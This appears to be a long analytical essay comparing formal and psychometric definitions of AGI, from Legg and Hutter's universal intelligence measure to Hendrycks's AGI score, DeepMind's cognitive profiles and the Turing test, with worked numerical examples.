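*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) has 71 entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are hard to reconcile. Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included "knowledge possessed", while Herbert Woodrow proposed "the capacity to acquire capacity". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which presents their own theory, Legg and Hutter ask whether Henmon's definition would make a library intelligent. They also note that definitions like Woodrow's make it unclear whether a child who learns quickly is less intelligent than an adult who knows far more.

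Legg and Hutter thought that many definitions of intelligence said the same thing in different words. Most describe a property of an individual dealing with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and require the individual to adapt to new goals and surroundings. They combined these features in the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They did not claim that this was the only correct definition, and conceded that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct.

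The sentence does not specify how wide the range must be or how much ability is enough, and a threshold for AGI would have to specify both. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025), which cites the same collection, still calls the question of what intelligence is unresolved in philosophy, psychology and AI theory.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into mathematics with the help of reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The measure adds up an agent's success in every environment of this sort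 that a computer could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
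- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program must run on some chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

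The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless in every environment except chess. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

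Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Finding K(μ) requires proving that no shorter program describes the same environment, which requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

Universal intelligence can be estimated, however. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a language with only eight basic symbols. Short programs come up more often by chance, so simple environments count for more. They discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 computing steps per turn and averaged each agent's rewards over the rest. The test is usable, but it measures performance in small abstract puzzles, which are quite different from tasks such as running a factory or drafting a contract.

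Even a perfect calculation of Υ would not identify the first AGI. The formula would rank GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on a continuous scale, but it does not set a score at which a system becomes general. The top score can't be the threshold, because it belongs to AIXI, which no real machine can be. Using human level as the threshold would require knowing where humans fall on the scale, which Legg and Hutter did not. They suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

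That was deliberate. The paper's conclusion opens with a 1992 remark by W. L. Johnson, who wanted a relative measure of whether one program is more intelligent than another, rather than "some absolute criterion".

### The choice of reference machine

The ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, X with a complexity of 1 bit and Y with a complexity of 3 bits. Their weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Agent P scores 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, while agent Q scores 0.6 in X and 0.9 in Y. P's total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625, and Q's is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4125, so P ranks higher. On another reference machine, the two complexities might be swapped. P's total would then be 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1625 and Q's would be 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.525, so Q would rank higher.

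| Reference machine | Weight of X | Weight of Y | P's total | Q's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4625 | 0.4125 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.1625 | 0.525 |

Neither agent has changed, but Q now scores much higher than P. With an AGI threshold of 0.45, only P would count as an AGI on the first machine, and only Q on the second.

A well-known theorem says that switching from one universal computer to another lengthens a shortest program by at most the length of a translation program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. That constant is harmless for many other purposes, but it matters here because each bit doubles or halves a weight. In the example, each complexity changes by two bits, which multiplies one weight by four and divides the other by four. A translator of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

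Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero. Their argument uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Some reference machines give this environment a very short program and therefore an enormous weight. AIXI then starts out nearly certain that departing from the policy would end all reward, and it never learns otherwise because the environment looks normal as long as it follows the policy.

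It follows that AIXI, the most intelligent agent under one reference machine, can score close to the minimum under another. Any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum if someone picks the machine to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

One possible defence is that these machines are contrived. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect on highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. However, nobody has found a principled way to choose among the simple machines. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built around lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments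 with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Most of the score therefore depends on which short programs are considered natural.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show that if every problem has equal weight, no method is better on average than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of these theorems in 1997.

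Across the eight possible sequences of three bits, from 000 to 111, every rule for predicting the third bit from the first two does equally well. For example, one program might always predict a repeat of the second bit, and another might always predict the opposite. After any given first two bits, the third bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so each program is right for four of the eight sequences.

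The result depends entirely on the equal weights. If 000 and 111 each occur 40% of the time and the other six sequences split the rest equally, the first program is right about 87% of the time and the second about 13%. Legg and Hutter make this point in reply to the theorem, because their measure does not weight environments equally.

The theorems rule out one kind of general intelligence, a system that outperforms its rivals on average over all logically possible problems, but not a system that outperforms people at every task people care about. Those tasks are a small and highly patterned selection of the possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern to find, so failing at them is no more a defect than being unable to predict coin tosses.

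### Efficiency and scarcity

Two other theories disagree with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formula has four main parts:

- the scope, meaning the set of tasks under consideration;
- the system's priors, meaning what its makers built into it beforehand;
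- its experience, meaning the practice or data it receives;
- the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far a task differs from what the system has already met.

The formula roughly divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks in the scope. If two programs are equally good at a game, the one that needed a hundred practice matches counts as more intelligent than one that needed a million or came with the winning moves already stored.

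The theories disagree sharply about the enormous look-up table of stored replies that the philosopher Ned Block described in a 1981 thought experiment. Legg and Hutter would call the table highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, however inefficient it was. Chollet's formula would give it a score close to zero, because its makers supplied all of its competence in advance. For the same reason, a language model trained on much of the internet can have impressive skills and still score poorly. GPT-4 may qualify as general by what it can do, but fall far short when its skills are weighed against the knowledge and training it was given.

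Chollet's theory also requires a choice of weights, because someone must decide which tasks belong in the scope and how to count priors and experience. This is especially hard when a developer keeps its training data secret. The formula also yields a degree of efficiency without setting a threshold for "general". Chollet uses humans as the standard, though he describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

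Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition Legg and Hutter include in their collection. Such a system has to act without knowing everything it needs or examining every option. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, has unlimited computing power and therefore falls outside Wang's definition.

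In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter object to the condition that an intelligent system must have limited resources. They argue that the condition is superfluous if every real system has limited resources, and wrong if some future computer has practically unlimited power, since it would be odd to deny that such a computer was intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller.

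Wang's definition treats scarcity as the condition under which intelligence shows itself. It does not divide ability by brain size, so the rat, though a good objection to that calculation, does not count against the definition. The first objection is stronger, at least for AGI. All three test systems have limited knowledge and computing power, so scarcity does not separate them, and the comparison depends on how well they adapt. Wang's short definition does not specify how much adaptation is enough, or whether learning within a single session counts.

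### AGI as a list of axioms

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes a different approach and defines AGI itself, with a yes-or-no answer. He does not ask whether a system is an AGI in general. He asks whether it is one relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. Given all of these, the system must satisfy nine axioms:

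- Breadth: it succeeds at all but a small share of the tasks.
- Adaptivity: it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- Transfer: experience with earlier tasks improves its performance on fresh ones.
- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in cost.
- Robustness: small changes to a task rarely make it do much worse.
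- Autonomy: it can pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each one.
- Tool use: it gets better results with tools than without.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Constraint adherence: it rarely breaks the rules set for it, and does not owe its success to breaking them.

Majumdar's definition does separate AGI from other systems, but only once whoever applies it has chosen the pass marks and the permitted failure rates. The axioms on tool use and transfer each require an improvement of a fixed size, so, oddly, a system that was already almost perfect without tools or earlier practice would fail to be an AGI because it could not improve enough.

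Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he considers one world consisting only of a task the system does well and another consisting only of a task it does badly. The result is unsurprising, but it makes precise a point that loose definitions hide. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show the same dependence in practice, since anyone using Majumdar's definition would have to state which tools and resources the harness may provide.

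Majumdar's summary of the fragility theorem, that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem guarantees failure only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. If the breadth axiom requires success on 95% of tasks, for example, that rate is 5%. A system that succeeds on 97% still qualifies if 1% of the tasks are replaced with ones it always fails, because its success rate falls only to about 96%. Replacing 3% lowers the rate to about 94%, and the system no longer qualifies. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system that was already at the pass mark.

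A companion theorem on robustness has a more serious problem. The axiom allows a small share of failures, but the proof counts any failure as a violation, which is correct only if the allowed share is zero.

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI, based on Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, no program can always decide correctly, from the code of any possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty arises because programs can run for ever. But Majumdar's agents work within a fixed budget, and behaviour within a fixed budget can be checked by running the program. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it prints a certain word in those steps. With a finite set of tasks, an examiner could in principle run them all, so it is doubtful that Rice's theorem applies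 to real systems, which have limited time and computing power.

Even if the result applied, it would rule out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every conceivable agent. Researchers could still gather good evidence about GPT-5. Similarly, engineers routinely prove that particular programs will finish, although no method can determine for every program whether it will.

Majumdar concludes that a self-improvement scheme makes no sense if it relies on a system certifying that it or its successor is an AGI. This affects few schemes, because a system could build better successors by testing them on particular tasks without deciding whether any of them was an AGI. He also concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a "category error". He is right about predictions that leave out the tasks, the scoring and the budget, but a prediction that states them is meaningful. His argument therefore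 supports more careful forecasts and does not show that AGI is impossible.

### Whether humans are general

The theories so far try to make generality precise, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose giving it up in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, so a definition that measures generality by what humans can do contradicts itself.

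Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is often considered the best chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better than he does. People find walking easy and chess hard because evolution prepared them for walking but not for chess. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks that are beyond them.

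Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

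That answer has some merit, because an ability that would require unlimited time and memory is a poor guide to what anyone can do. But defenders of AGI have better replies than the one Hassabis and Musk chose. Carlsen's defeats by computers concern his performance at one game, not his generality. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need people to reprogram it. Generality comes in degrees, and humans are far more general than a chess engine, though far from completely general.

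The argument from the tiny fraction of possible problems also counts all problems equally, though most have no pattern or no use. The same is true of the no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite to argue that a definition covering everything computable is not feasible. They list Legg and Hutter's definition among the failures. But Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not require strong performance everywhere. It gives every agent a score, including very limited ones, and only AIXI's perfect score is out of reach. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument when they say that breadth can reduce performance on individual tasks. A system with limited resources may predict protein structures less accurately if it must also learn to fold laundry. The size of this effect depends on how much the tasks have in common, and they acknowledge that learning several related tasks together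 can help.

Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. The new definition drops the word "general" but keeps many of the old problems. They leave "useful" undefined, and checking that a system could overtake people at any human task would require a list of those tasks or a fair sample of them. The definition is also harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, since matching people would not be enough.

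A defender can accept much of this criticism and keep the term by saying openly that "general" means about as broad as a human. The definition is then consistent, just as "room temperature" is consistent without being a fundamental constant of physics. But the threshold then depends on facts about humans rather than a theory of intelligence, so someone has to measure what humans can do.

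## Tests of human mental abilities applied to machines

Psychologists have been measuring people's mental abilities for more than a century. If an AGI is a machine about as broad and capable as a human, one way to look for one is to give machines the same tests and compare the results. However, the tests depend on patterns found in people, which machines may not share.

### The general factor in people

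In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster mental processing. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

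Factor analysis summarises such correlations by treating each test score as a common factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus everything specific to that test, including luck. If there is only one common factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a memory test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test that the factor accounts for, here 64% for vocabulary and 36% for memory. Spearman's common factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation across a set of tests.

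Much of the variation in test scores that the general factor, g, doesn't explain also has a structure. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model puts g at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, short-term memory and visual processing. Below those are many narrow abilities, such as induction. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this model, at least loosely.

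Psychologists agree much more about the correlations than about what causes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain them. Finding psychometric g does not prove that psychological g exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and the tests happened to share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

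On either interpretation, g sets no threshold for AGI, because it describes how people differ, not how able they are. If everyone's scores halved, the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who suggested that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the same pattern of correlations among AI systems, whatever their level, because general intelligence shows up among people at every level of ability. But measuring a correlation requires many systems, so under this definition no single machine could be the first AGI.

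### Why machines need not follow the pattern

Suppose someone tests a chess engine, a translation program and a weather model on chess, translation and weather forecasting. Each is excellent at one task and useless at the other two, so the scores correlate negatively. By contrast, people's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively, perhaps because people have similar brains and all grow up needing the same broad abilities.

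Language models resemble each other far more than those three programs do, but their scores may correlate for reasons that do not apply to people. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so a sample that spans several years will contain old models that do badly on every test and new ones that do well on every test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Developers also train their models on overlapping internet text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks.

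Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make the released models an unrepresentative sample. Size is another complication, because a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) strongly affects its performance on most tasks, and humans have no comparable design setting.

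These differences affect what a test score can show. A person who can explain what the Congress of Vienna was for can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, so an examiner doesn't need to check. A language model may be able to explain the Congress but completely fail to remember the conversation. Intelligence tests can be fairly short because human abilities are correlated, but a test of machines can't safely rely on the same correlations.

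### Looking for a general factor in AI systems

Researchers have nevertheless found strong correlations among language models. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that the models' capabilities reflected three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, rather than a single ability. Kearns notes that their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models.

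Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Both figures are higher than is typical for humans.

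They had also expected to find four narrower abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but testing for them produced impossible results, including negative variances. A simpler model, with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, fit the data acceptably. They found it only after trying several others, so it needs confirmation on new data.

The general factor may be so strong partly because of the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces random error but would tire a person. All the tests used text, and none covered spatial ability. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their finding "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only acquired expertise.

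*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. It treats this result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer asked whether the pattern changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. He used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but tends to give higher percentages because it does not separate out test-specific variation. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the general improvement over time, so the correlation is not just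 a result of newer models being better.

He also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to changes in how companies built models. At first they all made similar networks larger, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise, for example by building models that work through a problem at length before answering. This is plausible, but the rise depends on three early models and the lowest figure on four late ones. He acknowledges that he could not confirm a second factor statistically. Also, as models approach full marks on a benchmark, the small differences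 that remain between them are largely noise, which could weaken the correlations without any specialisation.

His evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general component from the scores on five benchmarks, he finds that the remainders mostly correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. However, the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. If the remainders vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. The pairs that remain positively correlated, competition mathematics with doctoral-level science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

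Kearns thinks the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. When he included size separately in a statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which accounts for less than a third of its variation. That figure may understate the effect of scale, since parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of data and computing power used to train each model.

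Even a well-established factor would only rank models against each other. Krakauer gives GPT-4 a general score of 58 on a scale where the weakest model in the sample scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. If he added a stronger model, GPT-4's score would fall even though GPT-4 hadn't changed.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its definition on the list of human abilities that psychologists have compiled. Under this definition, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors, including Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the current Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and Gary Marcus, who rejects the claim that AGI is already here.

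They chose ten broad abilities, mostly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that earns all 100 points is an AGI. They scored two models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
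| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has several parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask about the plot of a film the system watched the previous weekend. Retrieval covers producing ideas quickly and recalling facts accurately. One question used to test accuracy is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. Both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas quickly and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

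GPT-5's scores were extremely uneven, with full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide such gaps with what they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. The researchers think these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is, and that rereading becomes impractical for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

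A list of human abilities may not suit machines, since Ilić and Gignac looked for four of them in language models and did not find them as separate factors. That matters less for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to know whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do. A list of what adults can do is relevant to that even if the machine's abilities are organised differently. The equal weights are harder to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues did not derive them from data, and they acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable.

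Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, not just anyone with a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably fall short, perhaps in calculus or in judging musical pitch. Burnell and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper on measuring progress, object that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether GPT-5's score of 57% is far below a typical educated adult's or fairly close to it.

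Different examiners may reach different totals. The definition describes tasks without providing a fixed set of questions, so people must grade systems by hand and use their judgment. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but a contract or law that used the definition would need to specify who does the grading.

In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results cannot substitute for a total score, because Hendrycks and colleagues put the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, where full marks would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. They also distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without people and might come before or after AGI.

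### Combining the scores

An aggregation rule turns several scores into one verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, but they warn that it could mislead. A system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all the individual scores alongside the total.

One alternative is to use the lowest score, on the theory that a system is only as general as its weakest ability. GPT-5 then scores 0%, the same as GPT-4, although it did better in seven of the ten abilities. Another alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 again scores 0%, because any product that includes a zero is zero.

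Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise. He uses a family of averages that depends on a number p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, written as numbers from 0 to 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, the lowest scores get increasing weight. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which produces scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He used a slightly earlier set of scores, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.

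To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%, although he describes the value as small enough not to affect the scores. With the scores in the table above, replacing zero with one thousandth would give about 31%, and one trillionth about 4%. His final measure is more stable, and comes to about 22% for GPT-5 with no replacement.

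Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC test. Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer to these results than 58% is. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a combined score for ten abilities are different quantities, and there is no reason they should match.

Which system comes first can depend on the choice of rule. Suppose the pass mark is 70%. System A appears in March and scores 100% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth. System B follows in September and scores 70% in all ten.

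| Rule | System A (March) | System B (September) | First to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 70% | A |
| Lowest score | 0% | 70% | B |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 70% | B |
| Fourati's measure, without replacing zeros | about 36% | 70% | B |

People could agree on the ten abilities, the tests, the results and the pass mark, and still disagree about which system was the first AGI. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about whether excellence in nine abilities can make up for having none of the tenth. The answer may depend on what people want the system for. An employer whose work never requires the tenth ability would choose A, while someone who needs a system to handle unpredictable problems alone might prefer B.

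The disagreement disappears if the pass mark is 100%, because the average and the other rules then all require every score to be 100%. Fourati objects that averaging lets a system seem general while it fails completely in an important area. No such system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold, but the objection does apply to claims about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI. It would also apply if people settled for a slightly lower pass mark, which is likely because tests are imperfect. For example, an average of 95% allows one ability to score as low as 50%.

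The scores also depend on how the list divides abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. If they combined them and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would get 20% for memory. Its overall average would rise from 57% to 61%, and its lowest score from 0% to 20%. A finer division has the opposite effect on the lowest score. If they scored narrower abilities separately, GPT-5 would still have zeros for avoiding invented facts, visual reasoning and several tests of speed, even with a perfect memory for new events.

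A small improvement can also look like slow progress or a breakthrough to a forecaster, depending on how the scores are averaged. Fourati's graph includes a system labelled "GPT-6?", which is a hypothetical GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised from 0% to 30%, not Astra. With the published scores, that change would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%.

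### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues keep the results for ten mental faculties separate, which avoids having to choose a rule for combining them. Their framework, published in March 2026, builds on an earlier DeepMind proposal for levels of AGI. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

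Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' list, the DeepMind researchers' list does not treat mathematics or speed as separate faculties, but it does include attention, metacognition and social cognition. The DeepMind researchers want to measure speed across all the faculties because it depends partly on hardware. A fast system with excellent mathematics and poor social understanding could look considerably better on Hendrycks and colleagues' list than on DeepMind's.

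The two frameworks could also disagree about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rereading long records as a workaround for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. A model whose harness keeps good notes might therefore fail the first group's memory test but pass the second's.

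In their procedure, examiners first test the system on a wide range of tasks, using private questions that cannot have appeared in its training data, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. Adults with at least an upper secondary education then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. The AGI score does not include such a comparison with people.

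The framework describes two standards, the human median and the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, but makes neither the pass mark for AGI. Even the median standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because far fewer than half of the people sampled are above the median in all ten.

The correlations that Spearman discovered can be used to estimate how many people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the usual figure for mental tests, the proportion is one in eleven. A machine that met this standard would have a broader set of strengths than about 90% of the people in the comparison, so a definition that includes it requires much more than a typical adult can do, despite the word "median".

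Burnell and colleagues did not apply the framework to any real system, and the three profiles they show are of hypothetical ones. They found good tests for some areas, such as problem solving and perception, but large gaps elsewhere. The day after the paper's date, they announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. Entrants could try their tests on current AI models, but a profile also requires the human sample to take the same tests.

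## Tests proposed as thresholds

Testing a system in ten faculties, and giving the same tests to a sample of people, is slow and expensive. It would be much simpler to find one task so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. Deep Blue showed that chess is not such a task, because it mastered chess and could do nothing else. Chess had once looked like a candidate because it seems to require foresight, memory and judgment. Conversation seemed a safer choice because it can turn to any subject.

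### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, and both claim to be human.

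Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition. The answer to the addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might therefore think and still fail the test. This did not trouble Turing, because he was interested in what would follow if a machine succeeded.

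In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He presented the 70% figure as a forecast and did not call it a pass mark. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

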